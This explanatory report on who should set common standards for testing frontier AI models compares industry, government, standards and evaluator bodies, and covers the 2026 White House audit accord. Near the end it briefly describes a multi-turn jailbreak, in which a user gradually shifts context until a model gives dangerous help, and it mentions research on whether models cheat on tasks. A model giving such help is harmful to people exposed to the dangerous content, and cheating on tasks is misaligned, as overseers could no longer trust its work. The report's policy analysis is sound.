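The heads of the leading companies disagreed about who should have final authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*.

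OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, with no government oversight, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

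The Standards Authority's planned tasks are narrower than those Hassabis described: standards for tests before release, rules for reporting incidents, and certification of outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The working group has not settled whether the body should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government institute that already does some of this work.

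The authority's role would greatly affect whether results could be compared. If it ran every model in its own harness with the same budget, readers could compare the results. If it only certified auditors, two of them could measure the same ability in different but valid ways. Testing standards would fall between these two cases, depending on whether they fixed settings such as the number of attempts or only required evaluators to choose them sensibly.

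The body's scope would also limit comparisons. 李 reports that the first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the standards could cover their models later if those became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the three founders would write rules that their smaller competitors could not easily meet, and a demanding test can have that effect even when it is justified on safety grounds.

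### Four candidates compared

An industry body, a government institute, a formal standards organisation or an association of independent evaluators could set a common method. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence from developers | Access to unreleased models | Speed of revision | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High, but limited staff and money | High | By agreement | Moderate | Only if a law grants it |
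| Formal standards organisation | Broad, less specialised | Moderate | None of its own | Slow | Only if a law relies on its standards |
| Industry body | High | Low | Probably the best | Fast | Over members, unless the state backs it |
| Association of evaluators | High, but few people | Moderate | At developers' discretion | Fast | None |

A government institute can build its own tests and publish software that other evaluators use, as UK AISI does. But some members of the industry working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for the more complex tests that new models require. Even an institute that is independent of developers is subject to politics, because a government can change the institute's priorities after an election. Under Australia's plan, the AI Safety Institute would give expert advice and leave enforcement to the regulator.

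Formal standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), work through committees that seek consensus. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop, far longer than tests such as SWE-bench Pro stay useful. These organisations would be better suited to the parts of a method that go out of date slowly, such as how to define an attempt, calculate a confidence interval or record the harness used. They could leave the test tasks to someone who can replace them quickly.

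An industry body's members employ many of the people who know how to elicit a model's best performance, and they control access to the models. But they would be paying for the tests that decide whether they may sell their products. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. Critics still worry that the public governors' interests may gradually shift towards the industry's.

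Independent evaluators already have an association, the AI Evaluator Forum. Several of them have adopted AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which they work. It includes questions about conflicts of interest and says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR, when SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra, OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio disclosed that it got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. AEF-1 helped readers see that the test was rushed, but it didn't give SecureBio the power to insist on more time.

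Evaluators also have conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Evaluators reply that the field is small. NPR puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide, and someone with no connection to any developer may lack the skill to test its models.

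No candidate is strong in every column, so it may be better to divide the work. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes separating the definition of "safe" and "tested", the shared testing tools, and the evaluations. Only neutral funders would pay for the definitions. Developers could fund the tools, including a common harness, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, but they would not choose the pass mark. They could still influence results through the harness, as Anthropic's trouble with OpenAI's models in 2025 showed, so someone independent would have to check that it did not favour particular models. The evaluators would also need guaranteed access to the models, which only a law or a binding contract could give them.

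### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei proposed another way to get access, in which outside evaluators would work inside a developer with access like an employee's and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was interested in a similar one.

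Embedded evaluators could use the run records to find out whether a developer had published only its most flattering result or cut a test short to meet a deadline.

But an evaluator inside Anthropic checks Anthropic's tests, and one inside OpenAI would check OpenAI's. Both might truthfully confirm that their company had reported its results in full, and the two sets of results could still be impossible to compare. To make them comparable, the evaluators would have to run some of the same tests under the same protocol at both companies.

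The choice of Accenture also raises a question about independence, because another part of Anthropic works with the firm to sell Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. The companies did not address this possible conflict in their press releases. Accenture might still judge the safety work fairly, but a critical report could endanger a larger commercial relationship. Readers would need to know how the firm separates its safety evaluations from that relationship.

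### What the White House accord audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on controls and audits. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

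The external auditor's task, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is an audit of a company's procedures. Suppose one company's rule is to add safeguards if a model scores above 60% on a hacking test with one million tokens per task, while another company uses the same threshold with 50 million tokens. An auditor could find that both had followed their rules, even though the first company's model might score 75% with 50 million tokens.

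The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties and no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so the accord could still lead to a common method.

The White House has since added dates, but none of the milestones is a shared test. After a meeting on 3 December, it said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists both deadlines and a board review, also due by 31 January.

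Zuckerberg called the accord a start (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomed it as in many ways a positive step but noted that it left other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Shortly before the accord, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, said of the companies' voluntary efforts that goodwill was not enough. Desai asked who would audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business if auditors needed accreditation.

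Canada, France, four other countries and ten AI companies have backed a declaration called the Paris call, whose signatories agree to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. Enforcement remains unclear. The signatories have only promised to create standards, so the declaration does not yet enable readers to compare any results.

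### Whether outside findings change anything

Even a comparable result may have little effect if nobody has to act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations. The researchers identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company had linked to the finding.

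Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings, since a developer could have fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced a fix without crediting the people who found the problem. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart from inaction, so they cannot check whether evaluations make models safer. The study found a government policy response to 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one involved binding action.

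Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, wants measurement standards together with a duty to fix the problems evaluators find. The standards would make the duty easier to enforce, because a regulator could show that a model had failed a test whose meaning everyone accepted beforehand.

### Whether the science is too young

Some evaluators doubt that anyone knows enough to write such a test. Anka Reuel, whose team compiled the database of 102,000 published results, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said that when testers move from single models to systems of several agents, so many more things can change the result that "it's a mess". The Council on Foreign Relations also sees no settled science of assessing frontier models, because benchmarks become too easy and a certificate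 can be out of date as soon as the system changes.

Developers have found similar weaknesses in their own tests. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper of 13 November, which argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. A user can begin with harmless questions and gradually change the context until the model gives dangerous help. If a regulator had made single-prompt refusal rates a compulsory measure in 2024, companies might still be working to improve a figure that doesn't measure this kind of failure.

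The argument is much stronger against a permanent test than against any common test, because a method can be good enough to answer one question while the field is still immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, also told NPR that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the settings of a test. But he thinks evaluations have already produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

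Companies also have interests on both sides of this question. A developer that expects a poor score benefits from the view that the science is unready, while one that helped write the test benefits if it becomes compulsory early. Hassabis's plan to try the protocol voluntarily before requiring it would give researchers time to find its faults. But someone outside the companies would have to decide when it was "effective and robust", ideally using criteria published before the trial began. Those criteria could include whether several teams following the protocol got similar results, and whether its scores predicted how models behaved after release.
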